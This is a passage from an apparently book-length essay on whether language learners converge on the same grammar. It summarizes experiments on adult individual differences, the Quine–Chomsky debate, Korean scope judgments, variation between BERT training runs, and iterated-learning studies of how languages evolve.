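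Dąbrowska (2012), in *Different speakers, different grammars*, suspects that linguists rarely offer evidence for the claim that adult native speakers share the same grammar because it seems obvious from the fact that they understand one another. But English speakers also understand foreigners whose grammar plainly differs from theirs. Everyone accepts that adults differ in vocabulary and in their grasp of literary phrases such as "Had she known this". The dispute is over whether they also differ in the basic patterns of the language.

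### Passives and "every"

In *More individual differences in language attainment*, Street and Dąbrowska (2010) compared 19 postgraduate students with 31 people who had at most 11 years of schooling and worked in jobs such as packing or stacking shelves. Each person heard a sentence and chose which of two pictures matched it. For "The girl was hugged by the boy", one picture showed the boy hugging the girl and the other showed the reverse. For "Every mug has a toothbrush in it", both pictures showed three mugs with a toothbrush in each. One picture also had a loose toothbrush, and the other had an empty mug, so the sentence was false for that picture.

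The postgraduates made no errors. The table shows the other group's scores and how often each sentence type turned up in a search of the British National Corpus.

| Example | Correct, less educated group | Found in the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| The girl hugged the boy | 97% | Over 120,000 |
| The girl was hugged by the boy | 88% | 5,675 |
| Every toothbrush is in a mug | 78% | 8 |
| Every mug has a toothbrush in it | 43% | 0 |

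Guessing would give 50%, so the group as a whole did no better than chance on the last type. But Dąbrowska reports that individual scores ranged from 0% to 100% on the sentences with "every" and from 33% to 100% on passives. Some people with little schooling did as well as the postgraduates.

Street and Dąbrowska then tested 54 adults on basic skills courses and picked out 17 who did poorly on all three difficult types. They gave eight a short lesson on passives and nine a lesson on "every". Each lesson had an explanation and a few practice sentences with feedback. Their scores on the construction they were taught rose to nearly perfect and were still that high 12 weeks later. Their scores on the other construction didn't change. People chosen for low scores often improve on a second test by luck alone, but luck would have raised their scores on both constructions.

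These adults must have heard far more than a few passives before the lesson. Dąbrowska suggests that listeners learn grammar from a sentence only if they can tell what it means and also notice its form. People can understand most everyday passives without noticing the form. Anyone who hears "The cake was eaten by the children" knows who ate what without attending to "was" or "by". Counts of how often children hear useful sentences may therefore overstate how much they can learn from them.

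In a later experiment, Street and Dąbrowska used sentences such as "Sally was bitten by Rachel", where common sense doesn't show who bit whom. Of 32 people with little schooling, ten understood all 12 passives and seven did no better than chance. One person got 11 of the 12 active sentences right but only one passive, apparently by always taking the first name as the biter. Someone guessing would do that badly on the passives only about once in 300 attempts. This person's rule, like the first-auxiliary rule for questions, works for most sentences but fails on a rarer kind.

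### Endings on invented words

Polish nouns change their endings according to their role in the sentence. The dative ending, which marks, for example, the person who receives something, follows rules with few exceptions. Dąbrowska gave 36 Polish adults invented nouns, such as "zagezia" for a large bird like an ostrich, and asked them to complete sentences that called for the dative. Their scores ranged from 29% to 100% overall, and from 4% to 100% on nouns that resembled few real ones.

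Polish speakers with more education were better at putting dative endings on new nouns, and the correlation was strong (0.72). The less educated speakers used the right endings on real nouns but did not consistently apply the pattern to new ones. Differences in reading may explain this gap. In Polish conversation between adults, only 14% of dative nouns refer to inanimate things, compared with 62% in writing, so people who read a lot see the endings on a much wider range of nouns.

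*Literacy-related differences in morphological knowledge* (Dąbrowska, Pascual and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in Spanish. The researchers tested 47 older women in and around Seville, many of whom had missed school as children because they had to work or look after relatives. They presented invented verbs as words from a particular village and asked for their past tense. Women who were still learning to read gave the expected form 21% of the time, compared with 32% for those who had learned late in life and 50% for those who had learned as children. Individual scores ranged from 0% to 88%.

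Even the well-educated women got only half the answers right, so the task was harder than ordinary speech. Dąbrowska and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Spanish-speaking adults gave the right past form for 98% of real verbs but only 66% of invented ones.

The differences also appeared in a picture test, where the women only had to understand sentences made of familiar words. All three groups understood the Spanish for "the boy that is pushing the girl" almost perfectly. But on "the boy that the girl is pushing", the group still learning to read scored 51%, the late readers 66% and the early readers 84%.

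### Sentences with several clauses

Winckel and Dąbrowska (2024), in *Language Analytic Ability, Print Exposure, Memory and Comprehension of Complex Syntax*, gave harder sentences to 79 British adults, who had spent an average of 15.5 years in education. Each sentence stayed on the screen while people answered questions about it, with no time limit. For the first two types in the table, a sentence counted as understood only if the person answered three questions correctly. Sentences of the other two types had one question each.

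| Example | Average score | Range | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda complained that the fact that cycling in the main square is forbidden annoys tourists | 33% | 0–100% | 12.5% |
| James will be easy to persuade Walter to help | 22% | 0–88% | 12.5% |
| A child staring at a dog chasing a postman was afraid | 85% | 0–100% | 50% |
| Mr Peters showed her baby the pictures | 86% | 25–100% | 50% |

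The second sentence means it will be easy to persuade Walter to help James, and most people had trouble working that out. The average score on simple control questions, such as who was doing the showing, was 97%.

Winckel and Dąbrowska also looked at what predicted a good score. People who recognized more authors' names, a rough measure of how much they read, understood more of the sentences. So did people who were good at matching words that play the same part in two different sentences. How well people remembered sequences of shapes they had picked up without being told to look for them had a small effect. Working memory and attention had no clear effect after the researchers accounted for the other measures.

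Reading may help people understand complicated sentences, but people who find such sentences easy may also enjoy reading more. The word-matching test is hard to interpret too, because it may partly measure the same knowledge as the comprehension test. To do well on it, someone has to understand how a sentence fits together.

### Knowledge or performance

Katzir's distinction between knowledge and performance also applies here, because tiredness, a poor memory or an unfamiliar test can cause mistakes. The linguist Colin Phillips objected that Dąbrowska's tests measure how efficiently people interpret sentences rather than which interpretations their grammar allows.

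Dąbrowska (2012), in *Explaining individual differences in linguistic proficiency*, replies that the people who failed on passives did very well on active sentences in the same test, so they had evidently understood the task and were trying. If a problem with testing caused their errors, it would have to affect "The girl was hugged by the boy" but not "The girl hugged the boy". Dialect can't explain the errors either, since no dialect of English reverses the meaning of the passive.

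In an earlier experiment with only ten people per group, less educated native speakers did no better than chance on passives with unlikely meanings, such as "The dog was bitten by the man". Less educated people who had learned English as a foreign language understood nearly all of them. If nervousness about tests caused the native speakers' errors, it should have affected the non-native speakers at least as much.

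Memory is a more plausible explanation, because it is related to educational achievement. Ngoni Chipere tested it in 2001 with 18-year-olds who had low grades in English and struggled with sentences like the one about Linda. He trained some of them to repeat such sentences from memory. They got better at this but no better at understanding the sentences. Others got an explanation of the construction and some practice, after which they understood new examples almost perfectly and also remembered them better. So they seem to have remembered the sentences poorly because they didn't understand them.

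In the experiment with Sally and Rachel, the more accurate people were also faster. This counts against another possible explanation, that everyone knows the passive but some people save effort by assuming that the first noun did the action. People who took that shortcut should have answered faster than people who worked out the full structure.

The training studies are the best evidence that knowledge was missing, but they aren't conclusive, because a five-minute lesson could either teach people a rule or alert them to a clue they already knew how to use. Several people said they had been guessing before the lesson and that the explanation came as a revelation, which favors the first reading. Dąbrowska agrees with her critics that researchers should repeat the tests with other methods, as they have already done for passives. She also agrees with Phillips that differences between speakers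 don't refute innate grammar, though they do remove convergence as an argument for it.

The argument from grammar has a problem on either reading. If some adults know the rule but can't use it to understand a short sentence, they have learned the target only in a sense that makes little practical difference.

### A common core

Another objection accepts the results but holds that they concern peripheral parts of the language. *The Notion of the Native Speaker Put to the Test* (Vulchanova, Vulchanov and colleagues, 2022) describes Jan Hulstijn's distinction between the basic knowledge that all native speakers share and the extended knowledge that depends on education and reading. Full passives occur mostly in formal writing, and Winckel and Dąbrowska themselves call two of their four constructions unusual.

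They modeled those two on examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of grammatical theory, and point out that theorists presumably count such sentences as part of what every adult knows. The word "every" also seems to be at least as common in speech as in writing. But the pattern that people found hardest, "Every mug has a toothbrush in it", didn't appear in the corpus search.

People's writing also suggests a shared core of grammar. Shadrova, Linscheid and colleagues (2021), in *A Challenge for Contrastive L1/L2 Corpus Studies*, analyzed essays on set topics by native German speakers of similar age and background. The writers used the main parts of speech and the main kinds of grammatical link between words in very similar proportions, but differed a great deal in how often they used finer categories of verbs and nouns. This is only indirect evidence about grammar, because someone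 who rarely uses a form may still know it well.

*The Scope of Usage-Based Theory* (Ibbotson, 2013) describes a computer model that inferred grammars from what individual English-speaking children said. The children's grammars were very different at age two and had become more similar by three.

Adult speakers therefore don't all seem to end up with the same grammar, though their grammars still seem to agree on nearly all the sentences they meet. Even the people who failed on passives understood 97% or 98% of active sentences, and the Polish speakers with the lowest scores could use the dative of familiar nouns. Children reliably learn a large common core, but some healthy adults without a language disorder never master certain constructions outside it. *Multiple grammars within linguistic populations* explores the possibility that even speakers who agree on every sentence have different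 rules.

Children and adult learners also differ less sharply than the standard account suggests, in which all children succeed and most adult learners fall short. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* reports no significant difference between native speakers and adult learners on a picture test. The learners did worse at judging whether sentences were grammatical, but many scored within the normal range for native speakers.

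### Measuring disagreement in everyday sentences

Nobody seems to have measured how large the common core is. One way would be to sort a random sample of everyday sentences by construction and test a cross-section of adults on each type. The overall disagreement would then be

*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

where *f* is the share of everyday sentences that belong to a given type, and *d* is the probability that two randomly chosen adults would interpret such a sentence differently.

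Street and Dąbrowska's figures allow a rough trial of the method, with the less educated group's error rate in place of *d*. Passives make up about 4.5% of the sentences in their corpus counts, and the group misunderstood 12% of the passives it was tested on, which comes to about 0.5% of all the sentences counted. If the wrong answers were guesses, the group probably guessed right just as often, so it lacked the grammar for about 1% of the sentences. Sentences with "every" are so rare that misunderstanding all of them would add less than 0.01%.

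The true figure could be higher or lower. A collection of 100 million words contains far more than 120,000 active sentences, so the counts must cover only certain sentence patterns. Most of the collection is writing, where passives are more common than in conversation. But the calculation includes only two difficult constructions, and a language may have hundreds that are individually rare but common when taken together.

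An overall percentage can also hide serious gaps. Dąbrowska and colleagues cite a study of two Spanish-speaking two-year-olds who got only 4% of their verb forms wrong. The children mostly used a few very common forms, and they got some rarer ones wrong 33% to 46% of the time. A survey of adults would therefore need to report disagreement on each construction as well as the total.

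## The same sentences from different internal grammars

Two people could accept exactly the same sentences and still have different grammars in their heads. Philosophers have argued since 1970 about whether such a difference would be real. Experiments with Korean speakers suggest that a difference of nearly this kind exists, and that children don't get their version of the grammar from their parents.

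### Weak and strong equivalence

A grammar's extension is the set of sentences it allows. Two grammars with the same extension, even if their internal rules differ, are *extensionally equivalent*, which linguists call *weakly equivalent*. They are *strongly equivalent* if they also give every sentence the same structure.

Take a language with two nouns, "Ann" and "Bo", and two verbs, "saw" and "heard". Every sentence is a noun, a verb and a noun, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 sentences. Two small grammars allow exactly these eight:

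| | Grammar A | Grammar B |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence consists of | a noun and a verb group | a subject group and a noun |
| The group consists of | a verb and a noun | a noun and a verb |
| Structure of "Ann saw Bo" | Ann [saw Bo] | [Ann saw] Bo |
| If "did" can replace the group | Ann did | Did Bo |

The last row adds a short word that can stand in for the two-word group, so the grammars now allow different sentences. English speakers answer "Who saw Bo?" with "Ann did", which favors grammar A.

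But we could add a special rule to grammar B that "did" replaces a verb and the noun after it, even though B doesn't group them. The grammars would then be weakly equivalent again, though B would be longer. So a new construction distinguishes two grammars only if speakers extend their rules in the simplest way.

The way words are grouped sometimes affects what a sentence means. "Old men and women" can describe women of any age or only old ones, depending on whether "old" goes with "men" or with "men and women", but "Ann saw Bo" means the same whether "saw" is grouped with "Ann" or with "Bo". Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate of 697 bits for English syntax measures the choice of groupings, so they assume that speakers share structures as well as sentences.

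### Quine's challenge

The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that linguists had explained what it would mean for a speaker to have one of two equivalent grammars rather than the other. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagines two schools in Denmark. One teaches boys English from an old-fashioned grammar based on Latin, and the other from a streamlined modern one. The two grammars allow the same sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's speech, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it.

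Quine held that a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Native speakers can't state most of the rules of English, so in his view those rules fit their speech without guiding it, as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone. Chomsky wanted something in between, rules that speakers follow without being able to state them. In his view, when two grammars produce the same sentences, one can be right and the other wrong.

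Quine asks what evidence could show which of the two grammars is right. Speakers' judgments about which sentences are grammatical can't show this, because the two grammars allow exactly the same sentences. Asking speakers whether "ABC" divides into "AB" and "C" or into "A" and "BC" doesn't help either, because linguists are still looking for a test that would give the question a clear meaning.

The claim that speakers have one grammar in mind rather than another matters only if there are several manageable grammars to choose from. One might object that any other grammar producing the same sentences as the real one would be too contorted for anybody to have. Quine answers that linguists could then write down the most manageable grammar and stop.

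He suggests that speakers' readiness to turn one kind of sentence into another, or to draw certain inferences, might provide a test.

The Danish schoolboys have a rough counterpart in real children. Dąbrowska describes "analytic" children, who start with single words and learn to combine them, and "holistic" children, who start with whole phrases and learn to take them apart. She concludes that both groups eventually acquire similar grammars. Similar speech alone would not show how similar their internal grammars are.

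### Chomsky's reply and Lewis's distinction

Chomsky replied that a grammar is a real state of the speaker's mind, and ultimately of the brain. He saw nothing special in several grammars fitting the same judgments, since evidence never proves a scientific theory. Linguists can look for other evidence, and in *Knowledge of Language* (1986) he argued that facts about Japanese can bear on the grammar of English. If those facts reveal something about the innate equipment that all children share, they can count against an English grammar that this equipment would not produce.

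Experiments can help too. In 1966 Merrill Garrett, Thomas Bever and Jerry Fodor played people recordings with a click in the middle. The words "hope of marrying Anna was surely impractical" followed either "In her", which puts the main break before "Anna", or "Your", which puts it after. Listeners tended to report the click closer to the break than it was, although the recording of the shared words was identical. Quine could accept this sort of test because reporting a click is observable behavior. Later critics, however, suspected that listeners were partly guessing.

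In *Languages and Language* (1975), David Lewis distinguished a language from a grammar, which people in this dispute tend to confuse. For Lewis, a language pairs strings of words with meanings, and a grammar is a finite set of rules that produces those pairs. A community's conventions can determine which language it uses, because its members have to agree on what sentences mean, but they don't have to agree on the rules. Lewis knew of no promising way to make objective sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that produces the same language.

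In *Quine and Chomsky*, King reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine adequately, but disagrees with it. King prefers Michael Devitt's approach, which separates the rules that describe the structure of sentences from the processes by which speakers produce them. Two speakers' sentences could then have the same structure even if their minds worked differently.

I think Chomsky is right that evidence beyond ordinary judgments can count, and Quine is right that somebody has to say which evidence.

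### Where the Korean verb goes

In some languages, word order shows where the verb sits in the structure of a sentence. English speakers say "John often kisses Mary", while French speakers say *Jean embrasse souvent Marie*, literally "John kisses often Mary". A common explanation is that the French verb moves up past the adverb. Korean offers a test case because its verb comes last whether it moves or not, so children can't tell from ordinary sentences whether it does.

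The two possible grammars allow the same strings of words but different meanings for a rare kind of sentence, one that combines "not" with "every". Korean negation attaches to the verb and moves with it. In the Korean for "Cookie Monster didn't eat every cookie", the object "every cookie" sits between the verb's low and high positions. If the verb stays low, the sentence can only mean that he ate none of the cookies. If the verb moves up, the sentence can also mean that he didn't eat all of them.

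In 2007 Chung-hye Han, Jeffrey Lidz and Julien Musolino showed 160 adults, in eight groups of 20, videos acted out with toys and asked them whether a puppet's statements about the videos were true. In the key videos, Cookie Monster ate two of three cookies. Korean can put "not" before the verb (the short form) or after it (the long form). Adults accepted the puppet's negative statement about these videos 37% of the time in the short form and 46% of the time in the long form. Most individuals accepted it nearly every time or rejected it nearly every time, and four-year-olds split in the same way.

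Two other results suggest that people understood the task. When Cookie Monster ate none of the cookies, people accepted the sentence 98% of the time. Both grammars predict this, because someone who ate none of the cookies also didn't eat them all. When "every" was in the subject, as in "Every horse didn't jump over the fence", and two of three horses jumped, people accepted the short form 4% of the time and the long form 19% of the time. Both grammars predict that people will reject these sentences, because both put the subject above the negation.

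Han and colleagues proposed that Korean children, lacking evidence, pick one of the two grammars at random. *Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* (2013), the manuscript of a paper that Han, Musolino and Lidz published in 2016, tests three predictions of this idea. If each speaker has a single grammar, a person's answers should be the same for both forms of negation and should not change over time. If the choice is random, children's answers should not follow their parents'.

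| Who judged the "two of three" videos | Accepted, short form | Accepted, long form |
|---|---|---|
| 40 adults in 2007 (20 for each form) | 37% | 46% |
| 31 adults in March | 73% | 81% |
| 26 of the same adults in April | 77% | 81% |

The adults tested twice saw new stories the second time. Their average acceptance changed by no more than three percentage points for either form, and most individuals answered as they had a month earlier. They accepted the sentences far more often than the people tested in 2007, which the manuscript attributes to chance differences in who took part. Because so few people rejected the sentences, the retest provides less evidence about those who did.

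In the family experiment, 22 children aged four to five and a half and 21 of their mothers each judged eight sentences. Both generations accepted each form between 38% and 48% of the time. Children's answers for one form accounted for 96% of the variation in their answers for the other, but their mothers' answers did not predict theirs.

This counts against children copying their mothers, and also against a strong genetic influence on the choice. But with only 21 pairs, a correlation would have had to exceed about 0.43 to reach the usual standard of significance, so the study could have missed a weaker resemblance.

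### Is it really the verb?

Kim (2017), in *An Experimental Study of Phonological Variation and Variation in Scope Judgments*, found the same split among 26 Korean adults, using 15 crucial videos per person. About half accepted the sentences, and one person accepted them 40% of the time. In an earlier pilot with different background stories, most people accepted the sentences, so the split didn't appear. In one of those stories, a friend wondered whether a frog would eat all the cookies, which may have brought the "not all" meaning to mind. If a story can make that meaning available to people who would otherwise reject it, their grammar doesn't forbid it. But the pilot tested different people, so it can't show that anyone changed their answer.

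Kim also looked for the kind of independent evidence that Chomsky had in mind. Some Korean consonants become tense after certain other consonants. According to one theory of how grammar affects pronunciation, this should happen between object and verb only for speakers whose verb moves up. Kim recorded the same 26 people reading sentences aloud and found no relation between their pronunciation and their judgments.

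Either the theory of pronunciation or the explanation based on the verb must be wrong. Kim tentatively blames the theory of pronunciation, since one speaker pronounced the same sentence both ways. But the verb explanation predicts that speakers whose verb stays low will take "Toli doesn't drink beer often" to mean that Toli often goes without beer, and no Korean speaker understands it that way. To fix this, Kim suggests that the negation joins the verb at a different stage for the two groups.

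Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd objected in 2016 that the cause might not be grammatical, since people also differ in memory, motivation and attention. Han and colleagues rejected these explanations. People may also have had no settled view until the experiment forced them to choose, and then stuck with their first answer when tested a month later. The split in judgments is therefore better supported than the claim about where the verb sits.

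If the split does come from a random choice, it helps with the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Korean children seem to arrive at different grammars, as one would expect of learners who have neither evidence nor a shared preference. English-speaking children don't divide into followers of the main-clause rule and followers of the first-auxiliary rule, so evidence in their input or a shared bias must be guiding them.

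*Grammar Selection in the Absence of Evidence* adds that even a very small hypothesis class doesn't guarantee convergence. Children may have only two grammars to choose from, and still some acquire one and some the other.

### Networks from different random starts

Researchers can train the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random numbers, which they can't do with a child. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), R. Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen did this with BERT, an early Google language model. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of their training examples and the starting values of a small final layer.

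Every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples like those in training. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies would correctly classify "The doctor visited the lawyer" as not implying "The lawyer visited the doctor". Scores on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, and nobody could have predicted from the first test which copies would do better.

In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2025), Tian Qin, Naomi Saphra and David Alvarez-Melis traced this kind of variation to the training data. They trained small networks on tasks that included forming English questions. Networks learned the structural rule when the data had many deeply nested sentences, and a rule based on word order when the sentences were simpler. When the data mixed the two, some runs settled on one rule, some on the other, and some never settled. Korean children may be in a similar position, except that their data favor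 neither grammar.

Networks don't always vary this much. For *PolyPythias* (2025), Oskar van der Wal and colleagues trained language models of five sizes ten times each and found that nearly all the runs developed in much the same way. But they mostly compared the runs on general measures of performance, and BERT's copies also looked alike on one.

### How much agreement can hide

Suppose that 40% of Korean speakers have one grammar and 60% have the other. Two speakers chosen at random would have the same grammar with probability 0.4² + 0.6², or 52%. If a language had ten such independent choices, the chance that two speakers matched on all ten would be about 1 in 700. Almost any two speakers would then have different grammars, but they would still agree on almost everything anyone said.

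The argument from grammar can still hold if children learn different internal grammars, because learners also count as converging when their grammars agree on nearly all sentences. But agreement in ordinary use leaves open what learners will do in unusual cases, where a difference in an AI's goals might matter most.

Such differences are also slow to show up in ordinary use. If two speakers disagree about one sentence in 100,000, there is a 90% chance that they will agree on all of 10,000 random sentences. An observer would need about 300,000 sentences for a 95% chance of finding a disagreement. In the Korean case, the observer would also have to notice how many cookies were left. Han, Lidz and Musolino found the split with four crucial videos per person because they already knew where the two grammars would differ.

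## Communication as a force for convergence

Two grammars can coexist among Korean speakers because the difference hardly ever causes a misunderstanding. Other differences would cause misunderstandings every day. If half of a village named the chaser first and the other half named it last, two villagers talking about a dog and a child would mistake who chased whom about half the time. They would have good reason to start speaking alike, whatever rules they had learned as children.

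### A signalling game

In his 1969 book *Convention*, David Lewis treated language as a solution to a coordination problem. A convention, roughly, is a regularity in behavior that each person prefers to follow if the others do, although a different one would have worked too. Driving on the right is an example. To explain how signals get their meanings, Lewis described games in which one player knows something and sends a signal, and another player acts on the signal.

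Suppose a speaker sees a picture of either a dog chasing a child or a child chasing a dog, and can say the two nouns in either order. The listener has to pick the matching picture. Both get one point if the listener is right and nothing otherwise.

| | Listener takes the first noun as the chaser | Listener takes the last noun as the chaser |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker names the chaser first | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
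| Speaker names the chaser last | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

There are two equally good conventions, and once the players share one, neither gains by switching alone. In a larger community, let *p* be the share of people who put the chaser first. Someone who does the same succeeds with probability *p*, and someone who does the opposite succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the rule matters in a fraction *f* of sentences, following the majority therefore gains

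*f* × (2*p* − 1)

points per sentence. When *f* is 1 in 5 and *p* is 90%, that is one extra success in about six sentences. The gain grows with the majority, so people who adjust toward whatever works will end up with a single convention. But if 60% of speakers have one grammar and the difference matters in one sentence out of 100,000, joining them gains one extra success in 500,000 sentences. Nobody would notice.

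Adults keep making adjustments of this kind. *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution* (Chater and Christiansen, 2010) cites experiments in which pairs of people had to talk about unfamiliar abstract shapes. Each pair quickly settled on a shared way of classifying the shapes, which differed from pair to pair.

### Learning what other people do

Chater and Christiansen think that coordination also changes the problem children face. They distinguish N-induction, learning how the natural world works, from C-induction, learning to do as other people do. A child learning to catch a ball has to get the physics right, whatever other people believe, while a child learning to nod only has to match the people nearby. A nod means "yes" in northern Europe and "no" in Greece.

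C-induction is much easier, they argue, because the learner's biases help. If a natural process produces the numbers 1, 2, 3, the next could be 4, or 5 if each number is the sum of the previous two, or 2 if the sequence is turning back, and three numbers aren't enough to tell which. But anyone guessing what other people would say can confidently answer "4". The economist Thomas Schelling found something similar when he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York without arranging it first. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon.

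We can measure the advantage in bits. Suppose there are 1,024 possible rules, and earlier speakers chose the most natural one 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random. A learner who finds all the rules equally natural needs ten bits of information to identify the right one. A learner who shares the earlier speakers' bias needs only about 1.5 bits on average, because the first guess is usually right.

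Chater and Christiansen's main linguistic example is the rule for words like "himself", which nativists have often treated as too arbitrary to learn. They suggest that much of it could come from ordinary reasoning about what speakers mean. "John saw himself" can only mean that John saw John, so a speaker who says "John saw him" probably means somebody else. Over generations, this inference could become a rule of grammar, and children who reason the same way would find the rule easy to learn. In Old English, the equivalent of "He saw him" could still mean that he saw himself. Chater and Christiansen admit that this account is incomplete.

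Chater and Christiansen also argue that natural selection could not have built arbitrary rules of grammar into our genes, because languages change much faster than genes do. A rule would change before a gene that made it easier to learn could spread. This is a stronger objection to innate rules that vary between languages than to innate principles that never vary. If every language has always had structural rules for questions, that feature stayed the same while other parts of language changed. Chater and Christiansen do allow for genetic adaptation to stable features that are useful for communication.

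Shared bias helps only learners who have it. Chater and Christiansen say that a language invented by intelligent aliens would be extraordinarily hard for a child to learn, because the child would face a problem of N-induction. A neural network trained on English is in roughly that position, which may partly explain why networks need so much more text than children do.

### Languages that become easier to learn

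If languages adapt to learners, this should be visible when people pass a language along a chain. Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, tested this with 80 university students. The students learned an "alien" language that labeled 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colors and three kinds of movement. At first the labels were random strings of syllables. Each student studied 14 of the pictures with their labels and then labeled all 27. Those answers became the language for the next student, who again saw only about half of it. The researchers call this iterated learning. The students thought they were copying the aliens' language, and none guessed that their answers would go to anyone else.

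Each chain had ten students, and the first experiment had four chains. By the end, the languages had become so easy that some students reproduced their predecessor's labels perfectly, including labels they had never seen. The languages became easier by losing words, and the four chains ended with two, four, four and five different labels for the 27 pictures. In one chain, everything that moved horizontally was "tuge" and everything that spiraled was "poi", whatever its shape or color.

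In the second experiment, when two pictures had the same label, Kirby and colleagues showed the student only one of them, so that no label seemed ambiguous. These chains kept between 12 and 23 different labels, and the languages still became easier to learn. In one chain, nearly every label came to have three parts, for color, shape and movement. A student who had learned the parts could label a new picture by combining them, as English speakers do with "red" and "circle".

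Real speakers have no experimenter to remove ambiguous words, but they have listeners. In *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015), Kirby, Tamariz and colleagues replaced the experimenter's filter with a communication game. Two people learned the same language, then took turns describing pictures for the other to identify. In some chains, a new pair took over after each game and learned the labels one of the previous players had last used. For comparison, other pairs played repeatedly with no new learners.

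The chains with new pairs developed labels made of parts. In one language, "ege-", "mega-" and "gamene-" stood for three shapes, and endings such as "-wawa" and "-wuwu" stood for the patterns that filled them. The pairs who stayed together kept a separate, unrelated label for each picture. They could understand each other well, and nobody new had to learn the labels.

All of these people already spoke a language that builds phrases out of parts, so they might have been copying its design. To check, the researchers simulated learners that had no previous language and merely preferred short descriptions. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, gives the description lengths for a tiny language that labels four pictures:

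| Type of language | Bits | When the simulations produced it |
|---|---|---|
| One label for everything | 39 | New learners, no communication |
| Labels made of parts | 55 | New learners and communication |
| A separate label for each picture | 67 | Communication, no new learners |

Learning favors the shortest language and communication favors one that distinguishes the pictures. Labels made of parts are the shortest way of doing that.

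### How weak preferences grow

Kirby also explains how a slight preference can have a large effect over many generations. As a simplified example, suppose that part of a language can be regular or irregular, and that learners consider regular languages slightly more probable, by 51% to 49%. In each generation, there is a 10% chance that the examples fit both types equally well, in which case the learner picks the regular type because it is more probable. There is also a 1% chance that misleading examples make the learner pick the wrong type, whether regular or irregular.

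In each generation, an irregular language therefore has an 11% chance of becoming regular, and a regular one has a 1% chance of becoming irregular. In the long run, 11 out of 12 languages will be regular. A preference of 90% to 10% would produce exactly the same result. Kirby reports that in more detailed models, too, the strength of the preference made no difference, but learners who heard less data ended up with more regular languages.

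This depends on learners always choosing the more probable option. If they chose each type in proportion to its probability, only about 51% of languages would be regular. Still, the models show that a feature found in nearly every language need not come from a strict innate constraint. Kirby and his co-workers added genetic evolution to a model of this kind. The simulated populations ended up with a very weak innate preference and almost uniform languages, whether they started with a rigid constraint or no preference at all.

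### The number of people in the conversation

In *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission*, Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) doubted that new learners were necessary for such structure to emerge. Two people with a small, fixed set of pictures can memorize a label for each, but real speakers talk to many people about a growing range of things. The researchers put 24 Dutch-speaking adults into six groups of four and had them invent a "Fantasy Language" for shapes moving across a screen. Participants changed partners every round, and the number of scenes grew from eight to 23.

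Groups developed labels made of parts without any new learners joining. In one group, "hakima-hi-mwahp" meant that a particular shape was moving up and to the right, with "hi" for up and "mwahp" for right. Communication also improved. According to the researchers' statistical model, listeners picked the right scene about 29% of the time in the first round and 58% in the seventh, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

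But in the final round, two people's labels for the same scene still shared only about half their letters, and the trend toward more similar labels was not statistically significant. After two hours of trying to understand one another, the players had partly similar languages that worked fairly well, whereas children have years to learn from people who mostly speak alike already.

Raviv and colleagues then combined these results with results from 18 more groups, 12 of which had eight members. Structure increased with the number of partners a person had talked to. The number of scenes made no clear difference once they accounted for the number of partners. They argue that each new partner brings different labels, and nobody can remember everyone's label for everything, so people rely on patterns they can share.

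Outside the laboratory, large communities differ from small ones in more than size. In *Larger communities create more systematic languages* (2019), the same researchers therefore compared groups of four and eight in an experiment, and the larger groups developed more systematic languages. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Community size matters when people create a new language*, the small groups varied widely, and some never developed a systematic grammar. Eight people are still a very small community, and not every experiment has found that talking to more people makes a language more systematic.

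### Agreement without misunderstanding

Coordination best explains why speakers agree on things like word order, which they need to tell who did what. It explains much less about the finer points of grammar. "I donated the library a book" is clear, so *f* is zero in the signalling game and nobody gains by avoiding it, yet most English-speaking adults do. Speakers also agree that "Can the boy who swim will win?" is wrong, even though a listener could probably work out what it means.

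People may conform to such rules because they don't want to sound foreign or childish. That would still fit Lewis's definition of a convention, since they would prefer to talk as others do. But people can only conform to a rule after learning it, and a listener who understands a sentence without difficulty gives the speaker little sign that anything was wrong. Children must therefore converge on these rules mainly because of the speech they hear and the biases they share.

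The pressure to communicate can also be too weak to ensure that people learn a construction, even when they could misunderstand it. The adults who had trouble with "The girl was hugged by the boy" could usually rely on context in everyday life, so they had never needed to learn the passive to follow a conversation.

### Small errors over many generations

Languages change, so children can't be copying them perfectly. Welsh, Armenian and Hindi descend from a common ancestor spoken about 10,000 years ago, according to an estimate Chater and Christiansen cite. That is roughly 400 generations of 25 years. If each generation kept 99% of its parents' rules and changed the rest, parents would hardly notice the difference, but after 400 generations only 0.99^400 of the original rules, or less than 2%, would survive unchanged.

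Communication doesn't prevent a language from drifting over generations, because people need to understand their contemporaries, not their distant ancestors. A whole community's grammar can change a great deal while its members continue to agree with one another. People benefit from matching each other's usage, and they would benefit just as much if the usage they shared were a mistake.

A learner's mistake can even become a rule of the language. Roberts, Onnis and Chater, in *Acquisition and Evolution of quasi-regular languages*, simulated a language passing through 1,000 generations of learners that prefer short descriptions. The first speaker used every word in both of two possible positions. Later learners sometimes concluded that a word could not occur in one of them, just as English speakers reject "donate them money". A learner who happens not to hear a rare combination may decide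 that it is forbidden and never say it, so the next learner has no chance to hear it. Under some conditions, such exceptions appeared in the simulations and then remained stable.

Ibbotson notes that irregular forms survive if they are common enough for children to learn individually, but that children tend to regularize rare ones or never learn them. "Went" survives because children hear it very often.

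### Surviving languages are a selected sample

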